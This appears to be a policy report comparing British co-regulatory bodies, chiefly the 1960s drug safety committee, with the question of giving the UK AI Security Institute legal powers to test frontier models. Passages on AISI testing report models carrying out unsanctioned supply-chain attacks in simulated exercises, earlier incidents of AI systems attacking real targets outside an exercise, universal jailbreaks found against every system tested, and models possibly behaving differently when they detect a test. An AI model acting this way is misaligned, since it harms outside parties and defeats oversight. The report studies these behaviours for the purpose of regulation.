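# Lessons from British co-regulatory bodies for statutory frontier model testing agencies

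## What is co-regulation, and what changes when a testing body gets a legal basis?

In co-regulation, an industry-backed or independent body applies the rules for an industry, while the state recognises that body, oversees it or keeps enforcement powers in reserve. Britain has used co-regulation for advertising and premium-rate telephone services, among other things. Often the body started with no legal powers, and Parliament gave it, or a successor, a statutory basis years or decades later.

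Ministers now face that decision over artificial intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available) by agreement with their developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute cannot compel a developer to share a model and relies on goodwill. Only legislation would change that. Earlier British regulators went through such a change, and their records offer some evidence about how a law would affect developers' willingness to help, what the testers find out, and companies that would rather not take part.

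### From self-regulation to statute

Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement from the UK communications regulator, classifies regulatory options by how much legal backing the rules have. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with no formal state oversight and no legal sanction if the scheme fails. One of Ofcom's examples is the Internet Watch Foundation, through which internet companies standardised the reporting and removal of child abuse images. The Leveson Inquiry's *Techniques of Regulation*, a chapter from the report of the public inquiry into the British press, says internet providers cooperated because most of their customers did not want to see such images and the providers did not want to be known for supplying them.

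Co-regulation usually adds a backstop, a legal sanction that another public body can normally impose when the front-line body's own measures fail. Advertising is the standard British example. The Advertising Standards Authority has administered the industry's code since 1962, according to a UK Government case study. Regulations of 1988 allowed the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer protection regulator, to act against misleading advertisements. Before considering a complaint, however, the Office had to be satisfied that established channels such as the Authority had been tried and had not dealt with the matter adequately. An advertiser who ignored the Authority therefore risked action by a regulator with statutory powers, although the Authority itself had no recognition in statute, as the Leveson Inquiry observed.

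Under statutory regulation, legislation or a public regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them. For example, a company must satisfy a regulator about a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy before selling it.

These labels are used inconsistently, and the official definitions collected in *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) conflict. A Canadian government guide described self-regulation as in no way voluntary, while Britain's National Consumer Council applied the term to some codes with legal status, provided practitioners had a say in drafting them. The General Medical Council is often considered a self-regulatory body, yet its power to stop a doctor practising comes from legislation. It is therefore safer to ask which legal powers exist and who holds them than to rely on what a body's members call it.

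### What "statutory footing" leaves open

The same caution applies to AISI. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* summarises a government promise to put the institute "on a statutory footing" to strengthen its role, but mentions no particular power. The phrase could cover four different legal changes, some of which would affect developers far more than others.

The mildest legal basis is recognition, in which an Act of Parliament states that the institute exists and lists its functions. This may protect the institute from a minister who wants to close or merge it, and it may help with recruitment and budgets. Recognition alone places no obligation on companies, so developers would be as free to refuse a test as they are today.

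An information power goes further, because it lets the body require documents, data or, for AI, access to a model. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies technology and society, called for powers to compel access to models, their training data and documentation. Such a power normally works on request, which is a weakness when companies develop products in secret, because the regulator has to know that there is something to ask for.

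Under a duty to submit products, a developer must bring each new model to the tester before release, whether or not anyone has asked for it. Unless the law also makes release depend on the results, the company could submit a model, wait for the results and then release it whatever they showed.

Approval power closes that gap because its holder can refuse, delay or withdraw permission to sell or release a product. In June 2026, a peer asked for AISI to have a similar statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK, according to the parliamentary exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI law, with separate entries for model access, safety evidence before release, and the power to restrict or halt deployment.

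Whether the powers should be combined is disputed. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a testing regime means little unless someone can block a release based on the results, as medicines regulators can. But the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, described the science as too young for an independent test to certify that a system is safe. If that is still true, a regulator with approval power would be banning or clearing products on inadequate evidence. The objection is weaker against an information power, since even an immature test produces something worth knowing. The powers could also be split, with AISI continuing to test while another regulator held the sanctions, much as the Office of Fair Trading did for the advertising body.

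### What a tester needs from the developer

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. AISI runs automated question sets, gives the model multi-step tasks such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system, and has specialists try to get dangerous help from it. It also runs studies comparing what people can do with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The light automated round takes a few days, and the deepest work can take several weeks. Almost all of this testing depends on the developer. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, defines a closed model as one that outsiders can reach only through interfaces the company controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting for the public release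 is a poor substitute, because the commercial product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics, and any danger that turns up is already in public hands. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, the means to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own evaluators.

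A version of a model without safeguards may not exist until someone builds it for the test, because developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests at the same time as they train it for everything else, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). Testers may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The version under test may also differ from the one that reaches customers, a risk that the Ada Lovelace Institute likened to "bait-and-switch". If a statute granted "access" without defining it, a developer could comply by offering a restricted interface and a few days' notice.

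### Three outcomes to follow

For that reason, the first thing to follow in each case is cooperation, meaning what firms do beyond their obligations, and it would be a mistake to judge a change in the law by compliance instead. A cooperative firm might warn the regulator early about a problem, lend it technical staff, or change a product after an informal word. Cooperation has suffered if, once the law is in force, firms answer only the question put to them and route every exchange through lawyers.

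Information is a separate matter from willingness to cooperate, because an unwilling firm under compulsion may still reveal more than a willing firm under none. The regulator gains if it learns things it could not learn before, or learns them early enough to act, but not if it merely receives more documents. If documents arrive later, or if employees stop speaking frankly because their words could become evidence, the regulator may know less than it did under the voluntary scheme.

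The remaining outcome concerns firms that do not join a scheme, leave it, or do not submit their products to it. A law succeeds here when fewer firms or products stay outside the scheme, or when staying outside becomes a disadvantage. It fails when firms move abroad, withdraw a product from Britain, or redesign it to fall outside the legal definition. Ofcom regarded non-participation as the weak point of voluntary schemes in general and advised against self-regulation wherever individual companies have reasons not to take part.

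### Why a legal threat might help cooperation

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory in the field, which predicts that the power to compel firms can help a regulator keep a cooperative relationship with them. It pictures the regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the wide base, where officials try persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose civil penalties, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence, and finally revoke it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm resists and back down when it complies. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them. Above that is direct command with punishment, which is discretionary at first and automatic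 at the top.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion at the base of the pyramid depends on the sanctions at the top. A firm that knows the regulator can escalate has a reason to settle matters through discussion, and industry associations have a reason to discipline members whose behaviour might lead to harsher regulation for everyone. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that a regulator learns more by using both persuasion and punishment. People tell friendly inspectors things they would not tell stern ones, but they inform on others partly because they fear punishment themselves, and an agency that never punishes removes that motive. Braithwaite had watched safety managers at coal mines take the inspector aside and explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, but would pay if the inspector insisted. A safety team inside an AI company could conceivably use a legal demand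 in a similar way.

Under the theory, a regulator whose only sanction is drastic may be unable to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, and firms know this. A testing agency that could block a frontier model's release, but could not impose fines or partial restrictions, might have the same problem.

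The evidence behind the pyramid is thinner than its fame suggests. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, which Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns". They conceded that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, for example, could revoke licences but rarely did. Its restraint is equally consistent with the theory that the threat of a severe sanction makes persuasion work and with the warning that some sanctions are too drastic to use. Distinguishing between these explanations requires case histories that show whether firms changed their behaviour when the regulator gained the power.

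In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite adds that poor countries struggle to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations and need other organisations to apply pressure alongside the state. Britain is not poor, but it faces some of the same difficulty with American AI companies.

The word "voluntary" covers several situations. Black distinguishes four relationships between government and a self-regulating group. In mandated self-regulation, the government requires the group to make and enforce rules within a set framework. In sanctioned self-regulation, the group writes rules and the government approves them. In coerced self-regulation, the industry responds to a threat of legislation, and in voluntary self-regulation the government plays no part. AISI's arrangement fits none of these neatly, since the tester is part of the state. It is closer to another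 usage Black records, a bilateral agreement between government and particular firms with no legal basis. The coerced type is still relevant, because firms may cooperate before a law exists out of fear that one will be passed. If so, its passage may appear to change very little, although the prospect of it had been influencing firms for years. This is plausible, since Ofcom research cited by the Leveson Inquiry found that most self-regulatory schemes began at least partly in response to a perceived threat of state intervention.

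### The cases and their limits

The table lists the main British bodies for comparison, with AISI in the last row.

| Body | Voluntary scheme began | Legal backing | Trigger for legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Standards Authority | 1962 | 1988 (backstop for misleading advertisements); Communications Act 2003 (route to co-regulation of broadcast advertisements) | A European directive; later, confusion among four separate advertising regulators |
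| Committee on Safety of Drugs | 1963 | Medicines Act 1968, which created a licensing system and a successor committee | The thalidomide disaster |
| Takeover Panel | 1968 | 2006 | The European directive on takeover bids |
| Press Complaints Commission | 1990–91 | None for the Commission; a royal charter of 2013 offered recognition to successor bodies | Phone hacking and the Leveson Inquiry |
| AI Security Institute | 2023 | None as of November 2026 | Not applicable |

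There are too few cases for statistical analysis, and they were chosen partly because their records survive, which favours large, long-lived schemes over those that collapsed early. Other conditions also changed whenever the law did. After thalidomide, the 1960s brought the Medicines Act, but public attention and companies' own fear of another disaster changed too, so no one can tell which mattered most. A pattern that recurs in medicines, takeovers and advertising deserves more trust than one from a single industry, though the sample is still small.

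These industries differ from AI in ways that could make predictions based on them wrong. People who test a drug or an engine know fairly well how customers will use it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, whereas a general-purpose model ends up in thousands of products that its testers never see. Geography may matter even more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that most of the leading models are developed by firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed addressing this by making access for testers a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. The older cases provide only limited evidence of how much that market is worth to a developer that would rather not comply.

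## How well has voluntary testing of frontier models worked in Britain?

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, though it had no power to make developers provide them. Some tests took place before the models were released to the public and depended on the developer's consent, while others took place afterwards. Any law on testing should be judged against this record, because a law is worthwhile only if it gets the government something that voluntary cooperation does not.

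### The institute and its place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, established AISI in November 2023 (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). According to AISI, by mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. A government job advertisement from June 2026, Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, put the total staff at about 200. Two people of equal rank lead AISI: a chief research officer for the science, and a director for policy, national security and operations. The director's duties include "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust" in dealings with developers. Because testing is voluntary, AISI's work depends a good deal on how well its leaders get on with the companies.

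Several of those leaders came from the companies in question. In the summer of 2026 the chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties probably make it easier for the institute to ask for early access to a model. They also raise the question of how hard it pushes when it finds something wrong, and there is very little public evidence on this.

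Official sources differ on which department AISI belongs to. Its website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the GOV.UK page *AI Security Institute* lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. No statute would have prevented ministers from moving AISI, and the Cabinet Office answered press questions about it in September 2026, so the most likely explanation is that they moved it and the website is out of date.

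### How a test before release works

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released publicly on 3 September 2026, is a good recent example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test.

Voluntary testing starts with the developer's agreement, which has to cover the model's settings as well as the date of access. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra with "cyber classifiers", filters designed to block unsanctioned hacking. AISI tested the model with these filters turned off to see what it would attempt.

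The testers also need a question to investigate. AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would attack real targets during a cybersecurity exercise, a concern prompted by a series of incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI systems told only to complete such an exercise had attacked targets outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts one that happened during AISI's own testing of the company's Claude Mythos 5 model and affected real people and organisations. AISI concentrated on supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software or services the target relies on.

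Next the testers build a setting in which the model can misbehave without causing harm. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the whole exercise. When GPT-6 Astra issued a command, it received a plausible reply, but the command never reached a real computer.

AISI then ran the same kind of exercise on two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than either. This comparison is more informative than the rate itself, which depends on how the testers wrote the scenarios and how tempting they made them. AISI tested the model without its filters, so the result does not show how often the public product would carry out such attacks. A model may also act differently when it detects signs that the network is simulated.

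The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally reports its findings to the developer privately. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use these results to strengthen their safeguards and decide on deployment. AISI has no authority over those decisions. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, AISI described its tests in early 2024 as early warnings.

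Publication is the last step, and AISI publishes selectively. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare a model for the test, and it withholds results that are commercially sensitive or relate to national security. It published a summary and a technical report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the model's general release. OpenAI could have acted on the findings before launch, but a business deciding in the first three weeks whether to adopt the model could not have read them.

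### From Bletchley to more than 30 models

Leading developers voluntarily agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that AISI could test their models before release. Within months, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get early access to some developers' models, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the matter, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* (2024).

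The committee said the reports, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. It asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, what AISI had found, what the developers had changed as a result, and whether any of them had declined to make a change. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. The committee's reference to the "reported agreement" at Bletchley suggests that even the MPs responsible for scrutinising the policy were unsure exactly what the companies had promised. Computer Weekly asked the department whether AISI had tested all the models covered by the agreement, but the department did not reply.

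In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models throughout development, to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to release a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The commitments mainly covered how the companies would manage themselves and did little to settle what AISI was entitled to see.

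AISI's access to models did improve. Before it changed its name in February 2025, it had published results on four language models from major companies and carried out several tests before release. It had also signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and begun joint testing with it. AISI later named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models.

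The figure of more than 30 models comes from AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and summarised by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The best available number for the following period is less precise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's 2025–26 annual report, write that AISI's evaluations before release have identified "dozens of vulnerabilities".

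Both figures are hard to interpret. AISI tests models before and after deployment, so the 30 may include models it saw only after release. The 2024 figure of four counts only models whose results AISI had published, so the real growth may have been smaller than it appears. To judge how well the voluntary system worked, readers would also need to know how many frontier models were released over the same period, what share AISI saw before release and how long it had with each. The committee asked for much of this information in 2024. It is also unclear how many of the "dozens of vulnerabilities" were serious.

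AISI's testers used to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, within minutes. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies. AISI probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement, since it worked with developers on their safeguards. But the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, and the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

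### The interruption of September and October 2026

In June the American government had already imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect banned foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Commerce Department was worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Washington later lifted the controls, but in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

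On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for use in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It supplied the model only to approved organisations in the United States. American testing bodies received it, but AISI did not. Jones notes that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute when releasing a model. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI. In the same week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested.

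Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

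On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its ban. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the interval between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, so the interruption was probably longer. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reversal concerned unreleased models, so it is unclear whether AISI was ever able to test Mythos 5.1.

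### What officials confirmed

Only a small part of this episode is on the record. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether the institute had been given Mythos 5.1.

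Reports of the White House request rely on anonymous sources. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The US official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Because officials of both governments gave the same account, it is fairly safe to believe that the request was made. The evidence for the reversal is weaker. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters attributed it to the *Telegraph* alone, and representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

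It is also unclear how binding the request was. Reuters reported that the White House had asked the companies to wait, whereas Butcher wrote that it had ordered them to stop sharing. A company is formally free to refuse a request, but Anthropic had been through an export ban three months earlier and may well have doubted that a refusal would end the matter.

The public evidence does not settle why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Butcher attributes Anthropic's decision to the White House, but the model launched more than three weeks before the request became public. The US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which would explain the timing if the policy was already in force on 1 September. That week, however, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, which suggests that it was not, although American reviewers may have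 finished with that model first. Anthropic could have been following an instruction, anticipating one, or deciding for itself.

### Cooperation, information and firms outside the scheme

Developers cooperated with voluntary testing more than a sceptic in early 2024 would have expected. They gave AISI unreleased models, and some turned off safeguards so that the tests would be informative. AISI also reports privileged access to the companies' development approaches, beyond what anyone could infer from a finished product. Its relations with Anthropic survived both the cybersecurity incident and the September dispute, as shown by the two organisations publishing separate investigations of the incident on the same day, 23 October. Regulators want this kind of conduct, but it is hard to require by statute.

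Most of the evidence for this comes from AISI, including its recruitment material, or from its department, and both have reason to present the relationship favourably. Independent observers cannot check how often companies rejected AISI's advice. The companies may also have cooperated partly because of pressure. In February 2024 the government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, so companies that wanted to avoid a law had some reason to make the voluntary scheme look successful.

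The government learned things from voluntary testing that it could not have learned as an ordinary customer. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI had OpenAI's models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

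The weakness of voluntary testing is that developers decide how much AISI learns and when. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that does this has cooperated to some extent, and its model will still appear in the statistics as tested. The public learns less than AISI does, and often later.

Voluntary testing has worked poorly with firms outside the scheme. AISI had no sanction for a developer that withheld a model, and the committee's proposal to name such developers would have been the closest thing to one. Until 2026, being left out had limited consequences because AISI could still evaluate a model after its public release, although it would learn less, and later. AISI did not have that option with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never put on general release and at launch supplied only to American organisations. If developers increasingly reserve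 their most capable models for selected customers, AISI could be unable to test those models at all when it is excluded from early testing.

### When a willing company cannot cooperate

In 2024, MPs on the committee suspected that developers were breaking a promise for their own reasons, such as secrecy or haste. Voluntary testing failed for a different reason in September 2026. If the reports are right, companies that had been submitting models to AISI stopped because their own government asked them to. OpenAI is the clearer case, since it had given AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra only weeks before Politico reported the request. Anthropic's announcement that it was working to widen access suggests that it was willing too, though its earlier decision over Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain.

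A company's reluctance and an objection from Washington require different remedies. Britain can try to persuade a reluctant company by offering useful test results, or embarrass it by naming it publicly, and there are proposals to give AISI legal powers over such companies. None of these measures addresses an objection from Washington. If Britain legally required access and the United States prohibited it, a developer with its headquarters, staff and computing in the United States would probably obey the American government. The *Telegraph* reported that access resumed because a minister lobbied the American administration.

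Britain may not be able to avoid the problem by relying on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Politico's report of the original request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the *Telegraph* included Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could see again. If the *Telegraph* is right, the White House had also been deciding whether British officials could test Google DeepMind's models.

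## What happened when Britain's voluntary drug review became law?

Medicines are the closest British precedent for AISI's position. From January 1964 to August 1971, an expert committee with no legal powers reviewed new drugs before patients received them, and companies took part by agreement. A licensing system then took over, and no company could lawfully market a new drug without permission. As in AI, many of the companies were foreign. Hartley and Maynard (1982), in *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK*, counted 83 major manufacturers in Britain, of which 37 were American-owned, 31 European-owned and 15 British.

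### Thalidomide and the two pharmacists

In 1958 the Distillers company began selling thalidomide in Britain as a sedative. Three years later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects in children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant, and it came off the British market in December 1961. Fitzgerald (1998), in *The Regulation of Medicinal Products*, estimates that it injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, including 450 in Britain. At the time, British law placed few restrictions on selling a new medicine. Two government departments had set up a working party on the subject in 1959, but no bill had followed.

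Ministers turned to a sub-committee of their medical advisers under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead. The sub-committee advised that manufacturers should keep testing their own drugs and that an expert body should review the evidence. This interim advice appeared that November in Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. The reviewers would therefore read the companies' results and, unlike AISI, run no tests themselves.

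The full report came in the spring of 1963 and proposed a voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs as a stopgap until Parliament could legislate. The scheme could carry no legal sanctions, but health ministers could tell doctors if a manufacturer ignored the Committee's advice.

The sub-committee's only pharmacists, Sir Hugh Linstead and John Grosset, dissented. They thought the scheme would give the "appearance of safety without the reality". They objected that it needed the whole industry to take part and that its sanctions were few and weak. Even if every company complied, they argued, a company could still get a drug through review for one purpose and then recommend it to doctors for another, or change the formula afterwards. Nobody would oversee the manufacture of most drugs. Linstead and Grosset knew of no comparable country that managed without a statute.

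Lord Newton answered for the government in Hansard (1963) that a law on so large a subject would take time and that drug safety should not wait for it. He was right that a law would take time. The voluntary Committee was at work two years after thalidomide came off the market, but licensing did not begin until September 1971, nearly ten years after the withdrawal.

### Dunlop's committee

The Committee started on 1 January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. A company needed the Committee's clearance before giving a new drug to patients in a clinical trial and again before marketing it. Mansel-Jones (1971), writing as the Committee's medical assessor, describes both reviews in *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom*.

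Before a trial, the company sent in laboratory and animal results on the drug's chemistry, effects, short-term and long-term toxicity, and potential to cause birth defects. The reviewers wanted to know what the drug might do in people and how wide its margin of safety was likely to be. At the marketing stage, they looked mainly at results from patients and judged them against the company's intended use. A drug for long-term use, such as an oral contraceptive, needed further animal studies at that point. The Committee had a full-time professional staff of nine doctors and three pharmacists, two-thirds of whom worked on these reviews.

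Companies took part because their trade associations had promised that they would. According to Dunlop, whom Fitzgerald quotes, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain promised that no member would begin a clinical trial of a new drug, or market one, without the Committee's approval. Hartley and Maynard similarly describe a promise to seek the Committee's advice and abide by it. The promise did not cover companies that belonged to neither association.

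Dunlop thought public spirit only partly explained the industry's willingness. He recalled that, so soon after thalidomide, the associations were "quite glad to share some of the responsibility" for their products with an independent body. A company whose drug later caused harm could at least say that outside experts had seen the evidence.

The Committee's staff worked informally. If something in an application looked unsatisfactory, they rang the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter, according to *Red taping drugs* (1970), a *Spectator* column by a former assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*. The columnist put the average time for a marketing decision at under three months, and said no country with an equally sophisticated system was nearly as fast.

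Fitzgerald's figures, from the Committee's annual reports, suggest that it did not approve applications automatically. It received 6,054 applications over its lifetime and approved 4,935. It refused 254, and companies withdrew or abandoned another 621, leaving 244 undecided when the scheme closed. About 4% of the applications that reached an outcome were refused, and 11% were withdrawn or abandoned. Dunlop thought refusals were a fairly minor part of the job and gave more weight to persuading companies to change their plans, tone down their claims or warn doctors about a side effect.

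Companies generally did as the Committee advised. In March 1972 the health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, told Parliament that over the previous five years companies had carried out every recommendation to restrict a product, add a warning or change its recommended uses (Hansard, 1972). They had also taken a number of products off the market after informal talks. Neither the Committee nor its successor had to recommend a complete withdrawal in those years, so we don't know what would have happened if a company had refused to withdraw a profitable drug.

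### Drugs that bypassed the Committee

In July 1965 an MP asked which drugs had gone to trial or to market without the Committee's clearance. Kenneth Robinson, the minister of health, replied that the Committee had told him of five, all from different manufacturers, and that all five cases appeared to be due to a misunderstanding (Hansard, 1965). The Committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on sale.

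The Committee received 600 applications in 1964 and 874 in 1965. If the 1965 applications arrived at an even pace, it had received about 1,100 by the time Robinson answered. That makes one uncleared drug for every 220 applications, or a little under 0.5%. If applications for clinical trials are excluded, the rate rises to roughly 0.6%, assuming that about three-quarters of applications were for marketing, as in later years.

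Five is a minimum, however, because the Committee could count only the cases it heard about. It had no inspectors and no power to demand information. The sources also disagree on the total. Fitzgerald says the Committee reported only three cases of unapproved marketing to ministers in its whole existence, which contradicts the count of five by the middle of 1965. The annual reports cited for Fitzgerald's figure start in 1968, so the three may be later cases, which would make eight in all. Even eight would be very few compared with 6,054 applications.

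Robinson would not name the drugs or their makers, saying that to do so would be "invidious" now that the matter was settled. In February, according to Hansard (1965), he had told MPs that information about applications was confidential unless a company had marketed a drug without the Committee's advice or against it. Five companies had now marketed drugs without that advice, yet he still withheld their names. If these cases really were misunderstandings, his leniency was sensible and probably helped to keep relations friendly. But it also left publicity, the scheme's only penalty, unused in the one group of cases that Parliament knew about.

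### Why the Committee still wanted a law

In its report for 1965, the Committee said that it had not "been hampered in any way by lack of statutory powers", largely because manufacturers cooperated. In the same passage, it asked for legislation to make the arrangements permanent. These statements are consistent because the Committee had little trouble getting companies to submit new drugs, while the agreement left out much of what made medicines safe or unsafe.

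Fitzgerald lists three things the Committee complained it had little or no control over: labelling, whether drugs worked, and products already on the market when it began in 1964. Mansel-Jones adds manufacturing. Small firms that made standard preparations claimed to meet the official purity standards, but no independent body checked whether they did. These were largely the gaps that Linstead and Grosset had pointed out, and goodwill from the big companies would not have closed them.

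The Committee also had reason to doubt that the goodwill would last. The associations had made their promise in what Dunlop called the "somewhat emotional atmosphere" after thalidomide, and later managers might not feel bound by it. The government argued in a 1967 policy paper that statutory backing would reassure the public more.

The *Spectator* columnist thought the companies cooperated partly because they knew that defiance would force the government to legislate. In Hansard (1966), Robinson told MPs that the industry was cooperating fully, but that he would still introduce legislation "when Parliamentary time permits". By then cooperation could only influence what the law would look like, and it seems to have done so. Robinson promised to preserve the flexibility that the Committee's experience had shown to be necessary, and the Committee publicly welcomed this.

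### What the Medicines Act changed

Parliament passed the Medicines Act in October 1968. Robinson had set out its main provisions that February, in a speech recorded in Hansard. A company would need a clinical trial certificate before testing a new drug on patients and a product licence before selling or importing it. These replaced the Committee's two clearances with an approval power at each stage. The licence attached to the product, so the requirement applied wherever the company had its headquarters.

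The Act also covered the areas that the voluntary agreement had left out. Manufacturers and wholesalers needed their own licences, and the government appointed five inspectors as the core of a new inspectorate to visit factories. Advertisements had to match the terms of the product licence, so a company could no longer get approval for one use and promote the drug for another. Companies had to give doctors a data sheet in a standard format, listing the drug's uses, dosage and known risks.

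Ministers became the licensing authority, but the Act limited their power. They could not refuse a licence because of a drug's price, and they had to consult an expert committee before refusing one on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. A new drug did not have to be better than existing drugs, although the authority could weigh its benefits against its dangers. Robinson explained that a valuable drug for a grave disease might get a licence despite serious side effects, while an effective remedy for a trivial complaint might not.

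Under Dunlop, much of the argument over a refusal would have happened over the telephone. The new law gave the company several formal chances to argue. If the expert committee was inclined to advise against a licence, it first had to tell the company and hear its case, in person or in writing. If it still advised refusal, the company had 28 days to ask for the matter to go to the Medicines Commission, a new body that advised ministers on medicines policy. Ministers then decided, but they had to give the company another hearing if they wished to depart from the experts' advice. After that, a court could interfere only on narrow legal grounds, for example if ministers had exceeded their powers.

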